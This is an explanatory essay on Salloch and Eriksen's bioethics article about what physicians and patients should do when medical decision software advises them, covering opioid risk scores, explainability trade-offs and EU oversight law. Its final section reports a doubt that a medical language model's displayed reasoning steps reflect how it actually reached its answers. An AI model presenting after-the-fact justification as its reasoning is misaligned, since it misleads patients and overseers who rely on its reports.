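# Sabine Salloch and Andreas Eriksen on what humans do "in the loop" of medical AI

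## The article and the question it asks

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (2024) is a medical ethics article by Sabine Salloch of Hannover Medical School and Andreas Eriksen of Oslo Metropolitan University. It concerns software that advises physicians about individual patients, and the widespread demand that a "human in the loop" take part in the resulting decisions and be able to overrule the software. Salloch and Eriksen ask what that human should do. They argue that physicians and patients should reason about the software's output together, and that they should interpret each ethical principle in light of the others instead of weighing the principles against each other.

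The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the paper as a target article in September 2024 (volume 24, number 9, pages 67 to 78). A target article is a long paper printed in the same issue as short responses by other scholars, some invited and some submitted, which the journal calls open peer commentaries. These are separate from peer review, in which four anonymous reviewers had already read the manuscript. Seventeen commentaries appeared with this article, each two to four pages long. In one of them, *What are patients doing in the loop?*, Herrmann (2024) asks the title's question about patients. Salloch and Eriksen replied to the commentaries in number 12 of the same volume.

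### Software that advises physicians

A decision support system is software that gives clinicians predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. Such systems have existed since the 1980s. The article is about the newer ones built by machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in many past cases. Radiologists, pathologists and ophthalmologists adopted them early because their fields produce so many images.

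How much a system leaves to the physician varies a good deal. Salloch and Eriksen borrow a classification that Matthias Braun and colleagues published in 2021:

- A *conventional* system takes in patient data and returns a "statement for consideration", which the physician may use or ignore.
- An *integrative* system requests and gathers the data on its own, presents them to the physician and documents them in the electronic health record.
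- A *fully automated* system changes who has the authority to decide, and so replaces part of the physician's reasoning.

In eye screening for people with diabetes, a conventional system would grade an image that a physician gave it. An integrative system would retrieve the image and the patient's blood results on its own and file them with its findings. A fully automated system would decide whether the patient needs to see a specialist. The article's argument fits conventional and integrative systems most easily, because it depends on the physician still having something to decide.

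Much of the research on these systems compares their performance with that of physicians. A 2019 meta-analysis that Salloch and Eriksen cite covered 82 such comparisons in medical imaging and found that the systems and physicians performed roughly equally well. Salloch and Eriksen consider these comparisons a poor guide to how the two should work together. They observe that legal scholars have paid more attention to cooperation and to keeping the decisive steps under human control.

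### The legal demand for a human

In Europe, the demand for a human in the loop rests partly on data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include cases where the person expressly consents or a law authorizes the decision. Safeguards must then be in place, and these may include a right to obtain human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

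The word "solely" is important because Article 22 may no longer apply once a person has taken part, as when a physician reads a risk score and then signs the decision. But a signature is not always enough. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) discuss the case of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, where the courts treated the process as automated even though a human formally had the last step.

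The wording of Article 22 may yet change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the proposed change to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

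The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is more detailed. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when one's own judgment was better.

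Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets two starting dates for the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the safety laws in Annex I. Most decision aids that count as medical devices fall under the later date. Under the original timetable, every rule in the Act would have applied by August 2027. Systems already on the market when the rules start will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

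Even this arrangement may not last. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points to a Commission proposal of December 2025 that would make medical device law the primary framework for these products. MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, objects to the parallel requirements that remained after this year's negotiations and hopes the revision of the device rules will remove them.

### What the law and the guidelines leave open

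A physician cannot learn from these two provisions how to do the job well. Under Article 14 she must be able to override the system, but she has to decide for herself when to do so, on what grounds, and after talking to whom. This is the first gap that Salloch and Eriksen identify, although they write about human oversight in general and cite Article 22 but not the AI Act. They argue that regulators often seem to assume that adding a human will combine the strengths of human and machine, without explaining what the human contributes. The assumption looks even weaker when a machine outperforms physicians at an isolated task, because it is then unclear why the physician should have the last word on it.

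It is also unclear which human the demand refers to. Salloch and Eriksen cite a 2023 review of work on "meaningful human control" in health care, which found that authors most often have clinicians in mind. Patients come up less often, and then mainly as people who must give informed consent. Article 14 similarly concerns the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" and does not mention patients. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the article's provision on automation bias, arguing that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context of its use.

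Chiodo and colleagues offer a way to measure how much the phrase "human in the loop" leaves open. They model a decision process as a program that can pause to ask a human questions, and they count only "real queries", meaning questions whose answers can affect the possible results. If there are none, the human can only halt the program or let it finish, which they call *trivial monitoring*. If the program asks one real query and returns the answer as its output, the human performs an *endpoint action*. If it asks more than one, there is *involved interaction*.

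Chiodo and colleagues use a route planner as an example. A driver who can only accept or reject a single route is doing trivial monitoring, while one who picks from several routes performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver would work out the departure time, the kind of route and the number of stops through a back-and-forth with the planner. They argue that words like "meaningful" and "effective" must require more than trivial monitoring, but that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act indicates which arrangement developers should build.

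Salloch and Eriksen find their second gap in ethics guidelines, the obvious place to look for the missing instructions. The guidelines consist largely of lists of principles. A 2019 review of AI guidelines from around the world found that five dominated: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. In 2018, AI4People, a European initiative, had proposed a somewhat different five, including beneficence, autonomy and "explicability".

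Two principles can seem to conflict, as when the more accurate of two systems is also the harder one to explain. The usual advice is to weigh the principles and strike a balance. Salloch and Eriksen object that weight and balance are metaphors. Calling a principle weighty means that it matters a lot in this case, but doesn't help anyone work out whether it does. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook made principles standard in bioethics, appeal here to practical wisdom and to virtues such as "discriminating intelligence". Salloch and Eriksen agree that the physician needs good judgment, but object that saying so doesn't guide her in exercising it.

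Other critics had a different objection to the lists. Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles work in medicine because the profession has a common aim, a long history of shared norms, methods for putting principles into practice and ways of holding members to account. AI development, he said, lacks these or has them in another form. Salloch and Eriksen accept the point but regard it as a criticism of institutions. It does not address how anyone, in any institution, should reason from several principles to one decision.

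### Co-reasoning and integration

Salloch and Eriksen argue that both gaps arise because nobody has explained how people can bring principles together by reasoning with one another. Their thesis has two parts. *Co-reasoning* is their term for clinician and patient asking for, giving and testing reasons together, each treating the other as a source of valid claims. *Integration* means interpreting principles in light of one another to meet all of them as far as possible, without ranking them or trading them off. They present this as a change of ideals, not as a procedure, and deliberately leave open how hospitals should put it into practice.

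The two gaps may not share a cause. A hospital could give the human a definite task, such as writing down a diagnosis before seeing the machine's, without a theory of principles. A physician could also integrate principles alone. The two halves of the argument are connected by a strong premise, that there is "no way of identifying the relevant constraints" on a decision without listening to patients and interpreting their standpoint. Someone who rejects this premise can still accept integration as a method for physicians and treat co-reasoning as a courtesy.

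Both ideas come from Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher known for her work on Immanuel Kant and on bioethics. In *Constructions of Reason* (1989) she reads Kant as holding that no higher authority settles what counts as a good reason. Since people do not start out in agreement either, a claim is justified by being open to challenge from others and acceptable to them. O'Neill borrows Kant's phrase "fellow workers" for people who reason this way. They try to understand what others contribute, and they avoid relying on principles that others could not share. Co-reasoning applies this account to medical consultations. Integration comes from a later book, *From Principles to Practice* (2018), where O'Neill denies that there is any "metric for balancing or trading-off different types of norms". She describes practical judgment, the work of deciding what to do when several principles apply at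 once, as a search for an action that satisfies them together. Salloch and Eriksen combine these two strands of her work and apply the result to medical AI themselves, without claiming to report what O'Neill would think about it.

The "co-reasoning" in the article's subtitle, *Co-Reasoning and Practical Judgment When Using Machine Learning-Driven Decision Aids*, is between physician and patient, who discuss the machine's output. Readers could easily take the subtitle to mean that physicians should reason with the machine, which Salloch and Eriksen do not propose. A partner in reasoning has to listen, see the point of an objection and answer for a claim, and the article describes judgment about principles as a "genuinely human faculty".

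Salloch and Eriksen also count the people who design the systems as partners. What physicians and their patients learn from using a system should go back to its designers, so that physicians are not left at the end of a "one-way conveyor belt". Salloch and Eriksen give the example of a clinician who, in a user test of a decision aid, doubted that patients could grasp the concept of uncertainty. They point out that this is a factual claim about patients, and that the way to test it is to talk to some. A designer who heard only from the clinician might have removed the uncertainty from the display for no good reason.

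Salloch and Eriksen ask for much more than approval. Suppose a system recommends against an operation, and the physician reads the recommendation, sees nothing odd and clicks "accept". A human was in the loop and could have refused. If she could only accept or halt, Chiodo and colleagues would call this trivial monitoring. By Salloch and Eriksen's standard, she has left out the main part of the work, because she has not given the patient reasons for relying on the system or a chance to question them. A more interactive program would not by itself fix this. Chiodo and colleagues define involved interaction as taking place between a human and a machine, so a physician could answer many questions from the program without asking the patient any.

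## When a patient's account conflicts with a risk score

Salloch and Eriksen's clearest example of a physician believing a machine over a patient involves software that predicts who will misuse opioids. A high score may lead the physician to doubt the patient's account and refuse a painkiller that would have helped. They take the case from Giorgia Pozzi, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, who analyzed it in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023).

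Physicians in the United States already use such programs. One of them, Bamboo Health's NarxCare, uses databases of controlled-drug prescriptions to give each patient separate scores for the risk of misusing opioids, sedatives and stimulants, and an overall score for the risk of a fatal overdose. Clinicians see the scores prominently displayed, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Clinical Decision Support Tools and Pain Management*, although tools of this kind entered clinical care without rigorous external validation or regulatory approval.

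Pozzi objects that physicians treat the scores as "markers of trustworthiness". She calls this a testimonial injustice, giving a person's word less credit than it deserves. It is one form of epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. In a 2023 BMJ blog post, *How much credibility does my testimony deserve*, Pozzi gives three reasons why a score cannot justify disbelieving a patient. Automation bias may lead physicians to believe the score over the patient without good grounds. Spurious correlations may produce a score that does not match the patient's real drug use, especially if she belongs to a disadvantaged group. A program that many physicians use can also spread the harm much further than one prejudiced physician.

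In a 2021 Wired investigation of NarxCare, a patient said that a hospital had stopped her opioids because of a high score. Her gynecologist then dismissed her as a patient during treatment for painful endometriosis. Her score seems to have been high because prescriptions for her two sick rescue dogs appeared under her name, as if she had been collecting drugs from several doctors. The journalist also reports, in the article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, that other algorithms monitor physicians' prescribing and compare it with their colleagues'. Physicians who trust a high-scoring patient may therefore worry about their own prescribing records.

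### How much a flag tells the physician

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients would misuse opioids. The software flags 40 of them and 95 patients who would not, so about 30% of its flags (40 of 135) are correct.

A physician should not ignore such a flag, because it raises the patient's estimated risk from 5% to 30%. But most flagged patients would not misuse the drug. The score doesn't measure pain, and a patient can be both in severe pain and at risk of misuse, so a high score is no evidence that she is lying about the pain.

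Real flags can be right much less often. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model*, a study led by Stephanie Hooker of HealthPartners Institute, tested Epic's score, which is different from NarxCare's, on 704,764 patients in three health systems. Of the patients the software rated high-risk, 92.2% were false positives, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*. Of the more than 2,000 patients who did develop an opioid use disorder or overdose, the software had rated 185 as high-risk, according to Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*.

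Hooker attributes part of the problem to how rare these outcomes are. If only 3 of the 1,000 patients in the invented example would misuse opioids, and the software made errors at the same rates as before, it would correctly flag two or three people and wrongly flag about 100. Rarity also makes the software's 99.7% accuracy on low-risk patients look more impressive than it is, since a program that called every patient low-risk would have done about as well.

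### What the physician and the patient would ask

Suppose that one of the 135 flagged patients asks for an opioid for severe back pain. By Salloch and Eriksen's standard, the physician cannot justify a refusal just by citing the risk score. She tells the patient about the flag and that about seven in ten of these flags are wrong. The record lists three prescribers, so she asks what each prescription was for. The patient says that one is her dog's veterinarian, and asks what else went into the score. If the physician doesn't know, she has to say so, and she has learned something about how far to rely on the score. The patient might also ask what the physician would have decided without the score, and what she can offer for the pain if she refuses the opioid.

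The answers may not favor the patient. If she takes a benzodiazepine for post-traumatic stress disorder, the physician has good reason to be cautious, since combining benzodiazepines with opioids is a known risk factor for overdose, as another article in the AI Incident Database notes. But the physician's concern is now the drug combination rather than the patient's honesty, and the two of them can look for a safer treatment.

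A patient who intends to misuse the drug may be just as willing to talk. Forty of the 135 would misuse it, and some of them will have plausible answers. The conversation therefore helps most when it turns up something the physician can check, such as the veterinarian's name. Burns's reply to Pozzi, *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, describes the prescriber as left to "balance" the patient's credibility against the score. She learns more by checking the evidence for each than by deciding which one to trust.

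In a later paper, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss such conflicts more generally. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr. Parker, prefers close monitoring without drugs, partly because the patient is stable and because he has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is worried about bleeding.

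Pozzi and colleagues reject any general rule for settling such a disagreement, whether the rule is to defer to the system, overrule it or ask a second physician. Deferring neglects what the patient has told Dr. Parker, while overruling discards information she may have overlooked. A second opinion takes time in an emergency and may only add a third view. Dr. Parker might instead reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues also warn that physician and system can both be wrong when they agree, so she still has to think the case through.

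In the opioid case, likewise, the software has a list of prescriptions, while the physician can find out what they were for. She might compromise with a short prescription and an early follow-up visit. But in the blood clot example, the patient mainly supplies information and the physician does the reasoning. Salloch and Eriksen want the patient to question the reasoning too.

### Why the patient's questions should help

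Salloch and Eriksen's argument starts from O'Neill's "fellow workers", for whom reasoning is the opposite of one-sided power. A physician can use her control over prescriptions to get her way without giving a reason, but to justify her decision to the patient, she must listen to the patient's objections and try to understand them.

Salloch and Eriksen argue that a patient can contribute by asking questions and testing whether she has understood the answers. They do not expect her to know much medicine, and they accept that her physician will usually know more. They cite the physician and writer Jerome Groopman, who says that "a few pertinent and focused questions" can protect him from errors in his own thinking.

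A patient's questions matter because they force the physician to state her reasons. Salloch and Eriksen rely on research into accountability, which has found that people reason more carefully when they know they will have to justify themselves but don't know what kind of reasons the listener will want. A physician who expects a patient to ask "Why do you believe the score?" has an incentive to consult her own judgment first, and may notice if she has no reasons apart from the score.

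Salloch and Eriksen say that this goes beyond shared decision-making, the established model in which clinician and patient choose together, using the best evidence and the patient's informed preferences. They object to the word "preferences". A patient who says "those tablets were for my dog" is making a factual claim, not stating a preference, and the claim may show that the physician is wrong. They also object to talk of "empowering" patients if it implies that physicians help patients but not the reverse. They think patients should empower physicians too.

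The contrast is weaker against more demanding versions of shared decision-making. Sandman and Munthe's version, as summarized in *Premature consent and patient duties*, already requires a discussion in which both sides present, compare and evaluate reasons and are open to changing their minds. Even informed consent requires more than recording preferences. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, point out that physicians must tell patients the reasons behind a recommended therapy, which is harder when an opaque system supplied some of them. Salloch and Eriksen mainly add the claim that the physician will judge the machine's output better if she has to discuss it with the patient.

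### Does having to answer reduce automation bias?

This claim can be tested. The studies that Salloch and Eriksen cite on automation bias are fairly old. Goddard and colleagues reviewed the research in 2012 and found that the bias is common among clinicians. In a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera found that making users more accountable or informing doctors about the bias had little success. In 2008, Bahner and colleagues let people experience failures of an automated aid during training. This reduced the bias somewhat, but mainly for the kind of recommendation that had failed.

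The finding that making users answer for their decisions did little is awkward for Salloch and Eriksen, because it gives reason to doubt that answering to patients would do more. They reply that a patient "introduces a social and dialogical dimension" that may exert "a different and more dynamic kind of pressure". This difference is plausible, since a patient can ask a follow-up question before the decision, while an auditor may read a form weeks later. They also want the software to display the relevant data beside its recommendation, so that the physician can reason from the data.

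But a patient often knows less about the software than an auditor would, and may accept "the computer says you're high-risk" as an answer. In the opioid case, a physician who already doubts the patient's honesty may also feel little need to satisfy her, so the pressure to do so could be weakest where Pozzi's injustice is most likely. The authorities who monitor prescribing push the physician in the opposite direction.

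Recent evidence is inconclusive. Jackson, Brown and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026). Most were surveys or laboratory simulations, and only two took place in real clinics. Wrong advice from the software lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. In two studies, experts were less likely than less experienced colleagues to follow wrong advice.

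Showing clinicians an explanation of the software's advice improved their performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. These results give some support to Salloch and Eriksen's view that information on the screen will not be enough.

The factors that Jackson and colleagues report do not include having to explain a decision to a patient. Their search ended in May 2025 and left out smaller studies, so they could have missed a trial, but their review does not directly support the mechanism. In a fairly simple test, researchers could give physicians recommendations, some of them wrong, and require one group to justify each decision to a patient before making it, a second to justify it to a supervisor, and a third to make it without justifying it to anyone.

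Such a trial should also count the good recommendations that physicians reject. Jackson and colleagues describe real deployments in which clinicians turned down advice that conflicted with their first judgment, and patients' outcomes did not improve. If a physician has to defend relying on the software but not ignoring it, she may find it easier to ignore. Jackson and colleagues recommend "appropriate trust", which means accepting advice only when it deserves acceptance. In the opioid case, the physician would have to explain prescribing despite the flag as carefully as refusing because of it.

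Habit may also affect whether clinicians question a risk score, but only one study in the review followed their decisions over time. In *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support* (2026), colorectal cancer specialists tried a predictive model in simulated team conferences. One participant worried that people who used such a model every day would become less likely to question it. Another feared that excessive worry would lead the team to withhold surgery from high-risk patients, much as a physician might withhold opioids. Both were predicting after a simulation, but their concerns suggest that a short trial could miss part of the problem.

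### Whether patients can and should take part

Salloch and Eriksen anticipate the objection that co-reasoning asks too much, particularly of patients whose capacity to decide is limited. They answer that co-reasoning already exists in an early form in the practices they describe, so they are not imposing an ideal from outside. They add that physicians must integrate it with other concerns, such as efficiency. This second answer makes the demand more realistic but harder to enforce, because a busy physician can always say that efficiency left no time for a conversation. In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, clinicians under time pressure relied on the software to keep up with those who were not. The same pressure would also leave less time for discussion with the patient.

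Several commentators also ask where co-reasoning is suitable. In *Patient Diversity and Collaborative Co-Reasoning*, McDougall (2024) asks whether the role of fellow worker is right for all patients. Salloch and Eriksen had themselves borrowed her earlier idea that a well-designed system could prompt doctor and patient to discuss the goals of treatment. In *Limitations of Patient-Physician Co-Reasoning*, Kostick Quenet and Ayaz (2024) see potential in co-reasoning but discuss limits in people's capacity to reason and in their awareness of what they don't know. Herrmann discusses patients as fellow workers in the everyday use of medical AI.

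In *Co-Reasoning in Context*, Smith, Lang and Hurley (2024) discuss critical care and distinguish ideal from non-ideal settings for co-reasoning. Co-reasoning is difficult in intensive care because many patients there cannot speak for themselves. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) explains that the professional standard of shared decision-making in intensive care allows surrogates, such as relatives, to take part in their place. A surrogate can ask the physician why she trusts a prediction, but cannot report how much pain the patient is in.

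Salloch and Eriksen respond to the charge of vagueness by saying that the practical arrangements should depend on the stage of the consultation, the treatment and the patients. Some clinics may need a checklist for consultations, while others may need different software, procedures for working across professions or education for patients. This is reasonable for hospitals in general, but a physician whose patient has been flagged must still work out for herself how much discussion is enough.

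Another worry is that co-reasoning burdens patients with responsibility. Salloch and Eriksen respond with the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between treating someone as answerable, which means addressing her as a person who can respond to reasons, and holding her accountable, which means making her liable to sanctions if things go wrong. They want patients to be answerable without any added liability. The distinction is harder to maintain in the opioid case, because a patient who cannot explain her score may lose her pain relief, which will feel to her like a sanction. To maintain it, the physician must not treat a poor answer as proof of misuse.

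Holm and Ploug (2024), in *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, question whether patients need to take part in the reasoning at all. They compare the physician to a car mechanic, who knows far more about gearboxes than the customer does. The mechanic may simplify an explanation, but would act wrongly by refusing to explain when asked or by brushing off a polite challenge. The customer may also drop the car off in the morning and pick it up in the evening without discussing the repair. On this view, patients should be able to ask for explanations and raise challenges, but the physician need not start a discussion that nobody has requested.

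The comparison fits many consultations, but a mechanic's electronic diagnostics test the car, whereas physicians, according to Pozzi, use an opioid score to judge the patient's credibility. Holm and Ploug accept that a mechanic who dismisses a customer's description may commit an injustice, but they see no reason to think that electronic diagnostics make this more likely. There is reason to think that a score makes such an injustice more likely when physicians read it as a measure of honesty.

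Holm and Ploug also argue that the case for co-reasoning has nothing to do with AI. If having to answer questions improves a physician's thinking, it should also do so when she relies on a colleague's report or her own hunch. Salloch and Eriksen can largely accept this, since they describe medical AI as one application of a broader framework, but the argument weakens their suggestion that AI systems create a special need for co-reasoning. That need depends on whether physicians defer to software more readily than to other sources, and on whether they can question it. Holm and Ploug add that physicians already rely on pathology and scanning reports without easy access to whoever wrote them. A physician in that position may need someone to reason with before she can answer the patient.

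Holm and Ploug maintain that patients have no duty to take part in co-reasoning, even if physicians must make room for it. This is hard to dispute when someone is ill, frightened or in pain. But it makes patients' questions a limited safeguard against automation bias, because a patient who stays silent puts no pressure on the physician. She would still have to ask what the prescriptions were for and have her own reason for believing the score.

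## When an accurate system cannot be explained

A physician often cannot find out why a system gave its result. Hildt (2025) notes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that most of the best-performing models are opaque. A hospital may therefore have to choose between an accurate system that nobody can follow and a simpler one that makes more mistakes but whose steps a physician can trace. In *The Black Box Dilemma*, Jain, Srirambhatla and colleagues (2024) discuss this tension between accuracy and explainability, which is how far someone can account for a system's output to the person who asks. Salloch and Eriksen use the tension as their main example of why principles need to be integrated rather than weighed.

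### How 36 jurors chose

The finding they reinterpret comes from two citizens' juries, in which people without special knowledge of a subject question expert witnesses, discuss what they have heard and vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on the juries, which were held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The organizers chose jurors to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to match the results of a national survey on how comfortable people were with automated decisions.

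The jurors compared three kinds of system in four settings. Their votes were:

| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Job recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system: less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Random forest: as accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Deep learning: more accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

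In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly of the lives and kidneys that greater accuracy would save. One group compared a transplant match to a lottery, where the winner needs to know that she has won but not the order in which the balls came up. A few worried that doctors would follow an unexplained recommendation even when it was wrong.

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the public may value explainability in health care less than professionals assume, and they advise against a universal right to an explanation. Salloch and Eriksen object that this treats explainability as if it meant the same thing everywhere. In the juries, a "full" explanation meant that someone could trace the system's reasoning from start to end. Jurors who chose deep learning turned down that trace, but they did not vote on whether a doctor should tell patients how well the system works. Jurors in the kidney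 case thought doctors should still deliver the decision and answer patients' questions.

The survey in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* has the same limitation. Its participants read a single definition of explainability, the possibility of understanding how an AI arrives at its decision, and were told that more accurate systems are often less explainable.

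But the definition cannot account for everything the jurors said. Asked separately how important it is for an individual to receive an explanation of an automated decision, 25 of the 36 answered "not very" or "not at all" in the stroke case, and 23 did in the kidney case. Some may have wanted little explanation of any kind. The setup may also have favored accuracy. The researchers chose the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, not to match real systems. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those in the other two settings were people who would use the systems.

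### From weighing to integrating

A hospital can count the strokes each system finds, but if O'Neill is right that there is no metric for trading off norms, it has no unit for comparing them with explanations.

Salloch and Eriksen also argue that physicians should not usually think in terms of trade-offs. A physician normally has to satisfy several principles at once, and doing very well on one does not make up for failing another. In O'Neill's example, obtaining informed consent does not compensate for substandard care. Similarly, a clear explanation would not make up for a missed stroke.

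What a principle requires also depends on the circumstances. O'Neill observes that a way of bargaining that is normal between equals may coerce someone vulnerable. Salloch and Eriksen deny that surgeons who operate urgently on an unconscious patient have "outweighed" informed consent. In their view, the principle still matters, but the concerns it protects are not present in the usual way.

Salloch and Eriksen apply this to explainability by asking who receives the explanation. An engineer may need to know which factors led to a result. A patient may only need to learn that the system detects patterns in data, that experts classified the data beforehand, or that the designers weighted certain features to avoid missed cases or false alarms. A patient who has no use for an engineer's explanation may still need one of these. They call this difference "a change of meaning rather than weight".

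The last step is to use each principle to help define the others. O'Neill compares principles to equations that can be solved only with enough constraints. The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, but adding x − y = 2 leaves only x = 6 and y = 4. Similarly, "be accurate" and "explain" each leave many options open when taken separately. In the stroke case, if only the weaker system can provide a full trace, accuracy is a reason not to insist on one. Explainability also affects what the hospital should mean by accuracy. If a physician has to tell an 85-year-old how reliable the result is, an average over all ages is not enough, and someone must have tested the system on people of her age. The need for speed may then justify leaving most of the explanation until after treatment. Patients help to identify these constraints, so integration depends on co-reasoning.

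A trial in Copenhagen suggests that a system's accuracy in practice can also depend on explanation. Hildt describes a neural network that analyzed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognized more cases than the dispatchers did, and faster. In a randomized trial, however, its alerts did not significantly increase the number of cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognized, apparently because the dispatchers tended to disregard the alerts. Nobody has studied why. The lack of explanation may have contributed, but so may poor training or the large number of false alarms. If the lack of explanation was the problem, a service that chose accuracy over explainability would have lost much of that accuracy in use. Adding explanations might not solve the problem, though, because their effects were mixed in the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed.

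### When the principles still conflict

Salloch and Eriksen concede that principles can conflict, just as adding a third equation, x = 7, to the two above would leave no solution. One of the three would have to be dropped, and algebra cannot determine which. Doctors and managers may favor an efficient and reliable system that patients cannot follow. This is a real loss for the patients, and reasonable people may disagree about whether to accept it. Salloch and Eriksen want hospitals to make such decisions through representative bodies that include patients or their advocates, health workers and administrators. This is a fair way to choose who decides, but the members still have to compare the losses.

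A more serious weakness of the comparison with equations is that they stay fixed while someone solves them, whereas integration allows the meaning of each principle to change. A hospital that wants an opaque system could keep redefining "explanation" until its system met the definition.

A patient whom the system passes over for a kidney may ask what she could do to improve her chances. Some jurors voted for the partly explainable system because they wanted patients to be able to learn this. Telling her that the system detects patterns in data does not answer her question. If the hospital counts that as an explanation anyway, it gives her interest less weight while claiming only to have redefined "explanation". One way to check whether this has happened is to ask what she wanted the explanation for and whether she can now do it.

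Integration resembles an older proposal by the philosopher Henry Richardson, whom Salloch and Eriksen cite. Richardson suggests resolving conflicts between principles by specifying them, which means adding detail until they give direction in a particular kind of case. For example, "explain the system" might become "tell stroke patients how often the system misses strokes like theirs". Salloch and Eriksen also speak of specifying principles, but they want people to specify several principles together, with patients taking part.

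Salloch and Eriksen's account is closer to Beauchamp and Childress's appeal to practical wisdom than it first appears. On both accounts, a physician needs practical wisdom if the principles still conflict after she has interpreted them as well as she can.

Integration is more useful before that point, because someone who starts by weighing may give up an explanation that the patient could have had without any loss of accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues note that simple models are sometimes about as accurate as complex ones, in which case there is no need to trade accuracy for explanation. They also suggest that developers could run a simple model beside a complex one and show the results of both. Someone who balances carefully would look for such options too. The most defensible version of Salloch and Eriksen's position may therefore be that physicians should integrate first and balance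 only the conflicts that remain.

### Trust and deserved trust

Salloch and Eriksen say that simple explanations can be enough to establish trust, which they call "the success condition of explanations in this context". Holm and Ploug reply that trust cannot be the success condition. A clinician may know that some facts about a system tend to reassure patients and that others worry them. If her aim is trust, she should mention only the reassuring facts, but that would be deceptive and make her untrustworthy.

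The objection succeeds against the sentence as written, but that sentence fits poorly with the rest of the article, because a physician who manages a patient's impressions is not treating her as a fellow worker. Salloch and Eriksen could answer that they mean warranted trust, so that an explanation succeeds when the patient trusts the system about as much as it deserves. The physician would then have to disclose the system's weaknesses, and an explanation that lowered a patient's trust could be a success.

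This repair saves the argument but makes it more demanding. "It detects patterns in data" is true of good and bad systems alike, so it can't help a patient decide how far to trust one. She would need to know how often the system is wrong, whether its developers tested it on people like her, and who checks its results. A physician can tell her all of this even if the system is a black box, as long as somebody has collected the information. Salloch and Eriksen expect that information about data, bias and performance will not always be available in a form that every patient can use.

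More technical explanations can also create unwarranted trust in a system. Hildt describes a study in which three neural networks sorted brain scans by stage of dementia, each with over 82% accuracy. The researchers used a program called LIME to mark the brain regions that had influenced each result, and these regions only partly overlapped between networks. LIME approximates a network's behavior, so the regions it marks may not be the ones the network relied on. Showing a patient the marked scan may therefore reassure both patient and physician without good reason.

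Measuring trust won't reveal this problem, because users could trust the dementia system highly whether or not it highlighted the right regions. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticizes researchers for evaluating decision support mainly by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance, as if the user's task were to accept or reject an output.

In *Computer Says*, an August 2026 editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma recommend that systems display how uncertain their predictions are. They also warn that excessive caution can mislead when the evidence is strong. A physician who lists every conceivable flaw may put a patient off a system that would have helped, which is also a failure if the aim is warranted trust.

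### Could a language model join the reasoning?

A large language model can write out the reasons for a diagnosis and respond to objections, which a risk score cannot do. In *Reasons in the Loop*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2024) find the case for patients as co-reasoners compelling and consider what role language models might play. One of them, the philosopher Julian Savulescu, also contributed to *Reasoning-driven large language models in medicine*, a hopeful survey of medical models that show intermediate steps. In it, Wang, Xiong and colleagues say that these steps offer transparency and traceability. If they are right, hospitals might no longer have to give up accuracy to get an explanation.

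The written steps may not be how the model reached its answer. BMJ's *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* (2025) raises this doubt about AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. At least some of its apparent deliberation may be justification produced after the fact. Writing out the steps still seems to improve the answers, since versions that did so made things up 0.7% of the time, compared with more than 5% for versions that did not.

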